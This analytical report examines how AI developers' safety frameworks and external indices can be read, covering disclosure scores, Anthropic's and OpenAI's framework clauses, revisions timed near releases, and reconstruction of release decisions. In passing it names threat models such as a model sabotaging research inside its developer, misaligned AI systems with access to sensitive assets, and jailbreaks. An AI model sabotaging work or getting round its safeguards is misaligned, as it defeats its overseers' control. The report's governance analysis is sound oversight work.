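This matters most for protecting model files, the area with the worst result, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but its company scores are too low to produce that figure.) Some companies may have had good security and sensibly kept it secret. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so companies can evidently disclose something without helping thieves much.

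Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images. Their average was 92 per cent, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically. Companies that make either averaged 84 per cent.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because the study has no baseline from before July 2023. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean that early signing reflected good practice rather than caused it.

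### What developers disclosed because someone asked

The transparency index provides the clearest evidence that an index changed disclosure, because the researchers asked for specific information and companies then supplied it. Some companies set up internal processes to answer the 2024 edition. In 2025 the researchers sent every company a provisional score, and companies clarified, corrected or added to the information on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores then rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some of that gain came from correcting the researchers' mistakes, so it overstates how much new information companies disclosed.

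In 2025 the researchers also showed companies what an acceptable answer looked like, by giving them example disclosures for the first time. Almost every IBM answer followed the format of the examples. This copying did little harm, because a disclosure can achieve its purpose just by being accurate and useful, and IBM supplied the facts the index is designed to collect. It disclosed, for instance, that one of its models had cost about $10 million to build, a figure that outsiders find very hard to estimate. In a rating of risk committees, copying a template charter would be a warning sign, because a committee has to affect decisions.

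Wan and colleagues also report that the index led some companies to disclose how they protect model files. They contrast their finding that 8 of 13 companies did so with the earlier finding that 11 of 16 had published nothing. This change in the totals is weaker evidence of the index's effect than the researchers' statement that companies made new disclosures for it, because the two studies share only six companies, and only two of those, IBM and Meta, had scored zero in the earlier study.

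The evidence for the AI Safety Index is thinner. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported for the Future of Life Institute that five of the eight companies in the index had taken part in its survey for the first time. In 2026 five of nine took part, with another company replacing xAI, which had stopped answering. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he has an obvious interest in that being true, and the article gives no example of a decision that changed.

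The survey produced some information on whistleblowing, the subject of nearly half its questions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind either described theirs in the survey or had published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Outsiders can now compare policies they could not read before. But this does not show that any company wrote or improved a policy because of the index. Large employers have other reasons to have one, and some recent AI laws protect whistleblowers.

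### Separating an index from a law

Several companies published longer safety frameworks while they were under pressure from both the indices and new legal duties. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching American and European deadlines. California and the EU now require some developers to prepare or disclose such documents, and a company risks more by breaking the law than by getting a low grade on an index.

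Meta's 2026 framework describes risks in more detail than before, and the company's grade rose. The law and the index could each explain this. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. With only one company and three possible causes at about the same time, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

Comparing items that are scored by an index, required by law, both or neither would help separate the effect of the index from that of the law. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, two disclose each of three items at the start. An index scores the first item and a law requires it, the index alone scores the second, and neither covers the third. A year later, eight developers disclose the first item, five the second and three the third. The index then accounts for about (5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 extra developers, and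 the law for about (8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3. This assumes that the three items are equally easy to disclose and that the effects of the index and the law add up. In practice they may not, since a company that has to write a document for a regulator can publish it for an index with almost no extra work.

By this reasoning, the 2024 rise in transparency is the best evidence of an index effect. It came more than a year before the EU's code of practice for these models took effect in August 2025, and even the EU's AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers. Wan and colleagues also think the code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed for the 2025 scores. One of the index's leaders helped write the code, but the dates support this view, because companies prepared their reports in May and June, before it took effect.

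The code seems to have influenced what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework as a risk, matching a category in the code. Companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others, but this gap is weak evidence of the code's effect. Without IBM it would be about 4 points, and Mistral scored 18 despite signing the code in full.

It will become harder to separate the index's effect from the law's. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 indicators with the EU's template for summaries of training data, and they expect the law to raise scores from 2026. The alignment makes the index more useful for checking compliance, but it also means that a rise in training-data scores couldn't be attributed to the index alone. The index's effect will be easiest to isolate on items that no law covers, such as the cost of building a model.

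### A framework that its grader helped to write

SaferAI helped G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework. It later scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and G42's came third. SaferAI disclosed its role, and the high score does not show that G42 fails to follow its framework.

G42 could earn a high score from an honest grader, just as an ISS client could after adding scored items on ISS's advice. The score may be useful if the criteria are good and the advice led G42 to consider risks it had overlooked, but it cannot count as independent evidence that the company manages risk well. An assessor seeking that evidence would need to know whether G42 delayed or changed a model because of the framework, preferably from someone who did not help write the framework.

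The case also matters for reading other scores, because the AI Safety Index borrows SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers set the grades. If a framework does well with both, an investor has more evidence than one rating would give, but less than two independent ratings would.

### Whether conduct followed disclosure

Disclosure and conduct do not necessarily improve together. More companies answered the survey for the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, but Cumming reported that grades for current harms had fallen considerably from earlier editions, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. The incidents may have resulted from decisions OpenAI made long before it answered the survey, and from growing chatbot use. Still, an investor who took survey participation as a sign of falling harm would have been wrong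 that year.

Whistleblowing allows a more direct comparison between a policy and its use. Reviewers for the 2026 index found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta had a reasonable policy on paper, but it was enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company. Google DeepMind employees had complained of retaliation. These cases resemble the incentive plans under which companies made no awards, but Westphal and Zajac could count the awards, whereas nobody outside these companies knows how many employees raised concerns and were treated well. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no reported retaliation, but they disclosed so little that an assessor can infer almost nothing from this.

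Developers have also left undone the items that take the most effort. None ran a human uplift trial on the model that the index assessed. Such a trial compares people who have the model's help with people who do not, to measure how much it increases their ability to cause harm. Almost no developer obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside experts finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. The winter edition already scored uplift trials and independent reviews, so developers had at least six months' notice. Like the companies that took the easy points on ISS's equity plan scorecard, developers mostly supplied what took little effort. Six months is a short time to arrange a trial with human participants, though, and developers may have run trials on other models.

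While their frameworks became fuller, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, which were among the promises most likely to affect a release. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A wish for better grades cannot explain this, since the reviewers criticised it sharply. It suggests that competition matters more to these companies than the index does, at least for costly decisions.

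In its summary of the reviewers' findings, the Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for actual safety practice. It bases this on a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between what leaders said in public and how the companies behaved commercially and towards legislation. This gap does not show that the companies ignore their safety frameworks, because a company can lobby against a safety law and still follow its own framework. The whistleblowing records and the missing trials are better evidence for the institute's claim. The reviewers also share serious concerns about advanced AI, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action on it, which may have influenced how they read ambiguous cases.

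Across companies, better disclosure tends to go with better conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades for both information sharing and current harms. Careful companies may have more to report, or reviewers may give the benefit of the doubt to companies that tell them more. Meta is an exception, with the fourth-best grade for information sharing and a D− for current harms.

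### How much of the corporate evidence has a counterpart

Only part of the research on ordinary companies has a counterpart here.

| Finding about ordinary companies | Nearest evidence on AI developers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| They change a feature once they know that it counts | New disclosures for the 2024 transparency index | A comparison with information that earned no points |
| They pile up just above a pass mark | None | A pass mark, and enough companies to count |
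| Rated companies change more than unrated ones | None | Similar developers that no index covers |
| They adopt policies and leave them unused | Whistleblowing records at a few developers | A count of how often each policy worked |
| Some ratings predict later trouble and others do not | None | More companies and more years |

The first row is reasonably secure for disclosure but much less so for policies. One pattern in the transparency index does resemble the boards with exactly two women. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is plausible, but five companies can easily get similar scores by chance or because they run similar businesses.

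Almost everything about unused policies is inferred from fewer than ten firms, most of them known through their own documents and a few press reports. Having so few firms also makes predictions hard to test. GMI's rating helped to flag 17 more restatements among 1,489 companies, so we would expect an equally good rating of nine AI developers to flag about a tenth of one additional case. For now, the way to find out whether a safety framework affects what a developer does is to read it closely and compare it with particular releases.

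## Reading what a safety framework obliges and how it has been revised

A safety framework consists largely of conditional promises. A reader can analyze each one by asking what triggers it, what the developer must then do, who decides, who can overrule that decision, and what permits an exception.

Suppose a developer publishes this clause: "If our evaluations indicate that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, we will consider further safeguards, as appropriate, before wide release." The developer chooses the evaluations and decides what counts as substantial help. It only has to consider safeguards, so a brief meeting would satisfy the clause. The clause doesn't say who decides, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone overruled the decision. "As appropriate" excuses almost any omission, and "wide" lets the developer supply the model to a thousand business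 customers before considering safeguards.

A firmer version might read: "If biology students using the model complete three of the five steps in our published trial, no customer will get access until outside testers have spent 30 days trying and failing to bypass its safeguards. The head of safety decides. Only the board can overrule her, and if it does, it will publish its reasons within a week."

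A clause can be tested by imagining what evidence would prove a breach. A customer with access on day 12 would show that the developer had broken the firmer version, unless the board had published its reasons for an exception. It is hard to think of anything an outsider could find that would prove a breach of the vaguer one. The firmer clause may still be a bad rule, because the trial may test the wrong steps, but outsiders could tell whether the company followed it.

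### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

SaferAI's researchers asked similar questions of twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (including setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Scores on each criterion range from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

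Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a framework that combined the best existing text on every criterion would score 54 per cent. A score of 18 per cent therefore does not mean that a company does less than a fifth of what is feasible.

Most of the companies used discretionary language, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for important actions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues gave such wording fewer points than a firm commitment. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Meta 21, partly because Google DeepMind made heavier use of phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other assessments rate Google DeepMind higher.

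Readers often cannot tell who makes the final decision or can veto it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, because the thresholds tend to rely on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. This makes later weakening hard to detect. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" can later accept ten times as much without changing the text, whereas anyone could see a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

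Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks rather than companies' practice, and they warn that a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them may score too high. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. The criteria also record whether a process exists without judging its quality, so a company can earn points for stating a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

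Discretion is useful when nobody knows which safeguards will work on a model that does not exist yet. The law may also encourage it, since a company that writes "may" in its framework makes fewer commitments that it could be fined for violating. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

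### How far wording alone can raise a score

Suppose a company scores exactly the median in all four groups. Its overall score is

(16 + 17 + 21 + 20) / 4 = 18.5 per cent.

The company then rewrites only its governance chapter, copying the highest-scoring text that any developer has published on each criterion. Its governance score rises from 20 to 75, and its overall score becomes

(16 + 17 + 21 + 75) / 4 = 32.25 per cent.

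If it took the place of one of the two companies that scored 18, it would rank third of twelve, just behind Anthropic (34) and OpenAI (33) and well ahead of G42 (24), without having run another test, hired anyone or delayed a model. Even if it copied governance text only from Anthropic, whose text scored 49, it would reach 25.75 per cent and still rank third.

Copying the best text on governance would add 13.75 points to the overall score, compared with 8.25 for safeguards, 7.75 for identifying risks and 5.5 for analysing them. Changes in wording therefore raise the score most when they describe officers, committees and audits, which resemble the structures that ordinary companies add to improve their governance ratings.

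The calculation does not show that any developer has done this. Copying text can also expose a company to risk. A company that promises an independent audit and never holds one has broken a public promise, and in California it might be fined. If that risk is large enough, the company may hold the audit because of the text it copied.

### What OpenAI's framework permits

Another way to read a framework is to ask what it would let a careless management do. Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, call what a text makes possible its "affordances". For each risk in a broad public catalogue of AI risks, they recorded whether OpenAI's framework allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, ordered from weakest to strongest.

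They found that OpenAI's framework requests research and evaluation for a small minority of the risks and demands them for none. It requests systematic tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons or AI self-improvement. It requests research, but no systematic tests, on nuclear and radiological weapons and on models that go "rogue". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend safeguards for the most dangerous models, but the framework allows the company's leaders to ignore the advice and the chief executive to override every safety recommendation.

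Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is less convincing, because a framework that requires no special safeguards below some level permits deployment there but does not necessarily encourage it. In addition, their example, OpenAI's o1 model, came out in 2024, before OpenAI adopted the text they analysed.

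The finding on the chief executive is more useful, though somebody has the last word in every company. It matters whether overruling the safety staff has consequences for him. He will probably overrule them less often if he has to explain the decision to the public, or to a board that can dismiss him, than if he can do it in a private meeting.

OpenAI's framework also contains an exception for competition, added in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the other developer has done this, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

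These conditions have some force, since an outsider could check for an announcement. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and it cannot prevent the event that triggers the exception.

### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

Anthropic has published the longest record of revisions. Its framework is a good test of close reading because its promises vary widely in strength. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its most demanding threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that other dangers could arrive before anyone is ready for them.

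Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, together they give a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would require an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily produce a gain close to that.

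Anthropic's policy lists future measures in two columns. The first covers what Anthropic itself plans to do: research projects on security, complete logs of important development work, tests of its models' behaviour, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and public risk reports with outside review. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including making a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing a model. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A reader who mistook them for promises would greatly overestimate what the policy requires.

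The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether development or deployment can go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway, they need explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. A second check is sensible here because every developer in a race can make that argument. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

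The rules on delay depend on competitors. They apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those it has concluded cross the research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
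| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor is close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No required delay |
| It cannot tell what competitors have | Use its best judgement |

The third situation is arguably the most dangerous, and is easy to imagine. The first two require "clear" or "strong" evidence, so uncertainty about competitors will usually leave Anthropic free to continue. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the rules do not cover.

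### A trigger that went off in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the research threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerned a single model and the statement to regulators concerned the company's direction.

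The difference affects Anthropic's current obligations. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model. Under a literal reading, Anthropic can meet the threshold as a company before it concludes that any particular model does, in which case this requirement would not yet apply. The first rule on delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". An investor should therefore ask which current or planned models Anthropic counts as highly capable.

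METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier, after reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well above and below the policy's threshold, so even with its unusual access, METR could not determine by measurement whether the models had crossed it.

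METR may not have prompted the announcement Anthropic made five days later, since the company had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. But investors had some reason to trust the announcement, because the company's word was not the only evidence for it.

### Comparing versions with release dates

Developers can revise their frameworks at any time, so a reader should compare the old and new wording and check whether the change was made close to a release.

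| Revision | Before | After | Nearby release | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Frequent deadlines made the tests worse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No allowance for competitors' releases | Requirements may fall after a competitor's unsafe release | o3 and o4-mini, the next day | Such a release raises the risk whatever OpenAI does |
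| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Left out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question |
| xAI, August 2025 | Draft contained specific capability thresholds | Final text omitted them | Grok 4, the month before | None that Stelling and colleagues report |
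| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold added | Gemini 3 Pro, two months later | To cover a wider range of severe risks |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Duty to delay depends on competitors | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers ahead |
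| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Unclear whether steady progress could count as dramatic acceleration | It cannot | Models in the August risk report, dated a week later | The threshold should capture self-reinforcing progress |

Coincidence can easily place a policy revision close to a release, though the timing may look suspicious. If a developer releases an important model every 90 days and revises its policy on random dates, each revision has about a 9 per cent chance of falling in the eight days before a release. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, so on these assumptions the chance that at least one revision would fall in such a window is 1 − 0.911⁸, or about 53 per cent.

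Readers can learn more by checking whether the revised clause applied to a model released around the same time, and whether that model would have satisfied the old wording. xAI is the clearest case. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI released the model in July 2025, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The draft was not yet binding, so xAI broke no rule, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. But without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed them because they were flawed or because they were inconvenient.

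### Insiders and the standard for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 change narrowed the security part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, and also applied to the model that followed. That model, Claude Opus 4, was the first that Anthropic released under ASL-3. In its public log, last updated in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

The footnote mattered more than that suggests. Suppose ten employees have the skill to steal a model, two employees secretly work for a foreign state, and one person belongs to both groups. Under the old wording, the standard did not have to protect against that one person, and the new wording extended the exemption to all eleven people in the two groups.

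Anthropic's reason was that the weapons risk it was worried about came from many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (prompting that gets a model to bypass its restrictions) than through theft. The few employees who could steal the model would add little to that risk. For the related risk from automated research, Anthropic was worried about the model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

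This is a good argument about which attackers matter most. But it does not explain why Anthropic needed to make the change in May, since it had already reviewed in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered. Anthropic may have found while preparing Opus 4 that it could not meet the old wording, or Opus 4 may have been the first time anyone had to apply the footnote to a real model. Records of Anthropic's insider protections from April 2025 could distinguish between these explanations, but outsiders do not have them.

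### Revisions that add or clarify

Some revisions make a framework more demanding. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and Stelling and colleagues found that the company was the only developer to cover all four kinds of risk they suggest. But it scored only 12 per cent on governance, so a framework can cover more risks without making it clearer who must act on them.

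Anthropic made three smaller updates in the spring of 2026, before the system card for its Mythos 5 model came out in June. Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified that the research threshold referred to the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, because readers had pointed out that the wording could mean either. It also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause when no rule required it. Version 3.2 (29 April) strengthened a check on management by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat Anthropic had in mind.

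The July update, version 3.4, addresses a harder case, in which AI doubles the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, but progress does not speed up. Suppose AI progress has been running at 10 points a year on some scale. As easy improvements run out, it would fall to 5 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 10. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress.

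The change is defensible, although it also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the revised threshold. If it made the change to keep its next models below the threshold, as a sceptic might have suspected, that did not work for long.

### What version 3.0 gave up

The February 2026 rewrite matters most, because it changed what happens when safeguards are missing. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Neither commitment depended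 on what competitors did.

Version 3.0 replaced the unconditional promise with the rules on delay described above. It also introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as public targets and not "hard commitments".

The rewrite came at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. The current policy has no threshold at that level. A new category, misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, covers much of the same danger, and Anthropic must now report on it regularly whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. In that respect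 the new policy requires more disclosure than the old one, though less restraint.

### The case for revising

Anthropic's early thresholds were partly guesses. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic explained that it had chosen this trigger "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the danger. It also said that the abilities it had first considered did not justify the safeguards. A company that discovers such a mistake should correct it, because the wrong safeguards take money and staff away from better ones.

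Detailed rules can also make risk assessment worse. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams to complete tests on time instead of improving them. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round three days late and argued that the delay had produced better results. Another rule required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but nobody knew how to measure it reliably. Staff required to report a number they cannot measure will produce one anyway, and the report will look more certain than it should.

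A strict penalty can distort the judgement that triggers it. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop work at a cost of $1 billion a month, and the evidence is ambiguous, the people assessing the model have a strong reason to conclude that it has not quite crossed. If crossing leads to more reporting instead, it is easier for them to be honest. This may be one reason Anthropic was willing to announce in November that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected models, rather than wait for firmer evidence. That is only a plausible guess, because nobody can rerun the decision under the old policy.

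Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that a lone pause might help nobody. Suppose a careful developer creates a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 and a careless one 4 in 1,000, for a total of about 5 in 1,000. The careful developer then pauses, and its customers, investors and engineers move to the careless one. The pause makes the world more dangerous if the careless developer's risk rises to 5.5 as a result, but helps if it rises only to 4.5. The argument depends on whether a pause would add more risk elsewhere than it removes, a factual question whose answer will change over time. Version 3.0 does not assume that a pause would always backfire, but it leaves Anthropic to decide case by case unless one of its two scenarios for delay applies.

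Softer goals can also get results. One goal on the Roadmap was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal, the comparison and the deadline in advance, which makes the goal easier to check than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

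Outsiders can scrutinize a policy change more easily when the company explains it openly. Anthropic publishes past versions of its policy with a log of changes and, for many versions, a marked-up comparison. A critic can find the altered footnote, read the reason and dispute it. Stelling and colleagues note that without such a record, outsiders cannot easily distinguish sensible adaptation from weakening. This is an advantage over xAI's unexplained omission, but explaining why a rule was removed does not restore whatever protection it gave.

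### A rule that yields when it would bite

Critics reply that a rule which gives way as soon as it becomes burdensome was never a constraint. If a developer leads its competitors by a year and needs two months to build safeguards, it can wait and lose some revenue but keep its lead. If a competitor is only a month behind, the developer could lose first place by waiting. A promise to wait only in the first case doesn't apply when the developer would be most tempted to go ahead without the safeguards. The promise may still constrain the developer a little, because even a leader would prefer not to lose two months' revenue.

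Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew its unconditional promise before facing the conditions that supposedly made the promise unwise. Defenders can fairly answer that changing a rule in advance is more honest than breaking it under pressure. But the old promise gave less protection than its wording implied, since the board could remove it at any time.

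The promise had meanwhile brought benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that competitors then became interested in the same practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works as he describes, a pause might spread in the same way, which would weaken the argument for dropping the promise. He could answer that a pause is harder to imitate than a published framework, but then the race would mainly spread practices that are easy to imitate.

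Exceptions for competition can also reinforce one another. Suppose safeguards run on a scale from 0 to 10, three developers are at 8, and a fourth releases a similar model at 5. If all three have a clause like OpenAI's, each may drop to 6 and still be more protective than the fourth. If the fourth then drops to 3, the others may drop to 4. Every step could follow the published rules if each developer judged the extra risk to be small. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to match careful competitors, but it sets no minimum that would force a delay when one competitor is careless.

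The critics' argument is strongest when a company keeps a warning threshold but removes the consequence of reaching it, because the framework then no longer requires anyone to stop. The argument is weaker when a company gives its testers more time or clarifies ambiguous wording, since these changes remove little protection. Readers can check for removed consequences by comparing the action attached to each threshold in the new version with the one in the previous version.

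Events at the end of November 2026 complicate both sides' case. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. A reader would have predicted less restraint from the rules on delay alone. Yet in the same essay, Amodei argues that the industry should slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

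Defenders can point out that Anthropic held back models without an unconditional promise to do so, though critics can respond that a company which pauses at its own discretion can resume the same way. The commentator Zvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes does not. Amodei described the six-week delay as a proactive step and not a response to a particular safety risk, so the delay cannot simply be attributed to the framework. The best evidence of the framework's role would be internal records from the three weeks between the filing of 10 November and the announcement. They might show that the research threshold led managers to propose the pause, or that the managers had already decided on it for other reasons.

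## Reconstructing a release decision

Outsiders may never see records that explain Anthropic's November pause. They can still learn a good deal about a release by comparing the framework with what the developer published around the launch, if they take the steps in order.

### The procedure

The first step is to find the version of the framework in force on the day of release and save it with the system card, because developers edit both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and OpenAI changed it on three later dates that month. One change added a warning that a model may be unreliable in other settings even if it shows no failures in alignment tests. Someone who reads only the current version might assume customers saw this warning at launch.

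The next step is to establish what the tests showed, keeping the results separate from the developer's conclusion, since most thresholds leave room for judgement. One can then list what the rule required of a model with those results, including any duties that applied before release.

The fourth step is to find out who decided and exactly what they released. A developer can release a model but withhold some functions, or offer it in an app but not to companies that want to build it into their own software.

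The last step is to ask what the company would have done without the rule. An earlier launch plan is the best evidence. If no such plan is available, other useful evidence includes how the company treated a similar model below the threshold, how a competitor without the rule treated a similar model, and which measures began on the day the company decided its model might have reached the threshold.

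Suppose a framework requires 30 days of outside testing for any model that scores 50 or more on a cyber test, and a new model scores 58. Reconstructing the release decision could lead to five different findings.

| Finding | What happened in the example |
|---|---|
| The company broke the rule | It released the model after 10 days of testing |
| The company rewrote the rule first | It raised the threshold to 60 a week before the release |
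| The company followed the rule, but the rule changed nothing | Testing lasted 40 days, as the company had already agreed with a large customer |
| The company held back for reasons outside the rule | Testing took 30 days, and a copyright lawsuit then delayed the launch by three months |
| The rule was binding | The company had planned to launch after 10 days and waited another 20 |

Each finding applies to a single clause, because a company can obey one clause and break another on the same day. A rule may also have had some effect even if the company broke it. For example, the company may have planned no outside testing, then allowed 25 days of it because of the rule, which was still less than the rule required.

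### Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card or the test results it had promised. Its framework was still a draft, so the case depends largely on the first step, deciding whether a published draft counts as a rule. If it does, xAI broke the rule; otherwise, xAI had no capability thresholds in force to break. "Rewrote the rule first" does not fit, because xAI dropped the draft's cyber thresholds after the release.

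The missing card is the clearer failure because sharing test results is a small burden compared with delaying a model, and xAI did not need a final framework to do it. Without the card, outsiders could not carry out the second step of the procedure on the day of release.

Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google held that an experimental version did not yet need one. Google had signed the White House commitments, which include reporting on safety, so whether the card was late depends on what counts as a release. The label "experimental" is a poor guide to that, because people could already use the model.

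A late card is evidence about disclosure, but it doesn't show how Google decided to release the model. Google may have finished every test before anyone outside the company used the model, or it may have been testing until the day it published the card. An assessor would need the test dates to tell which.

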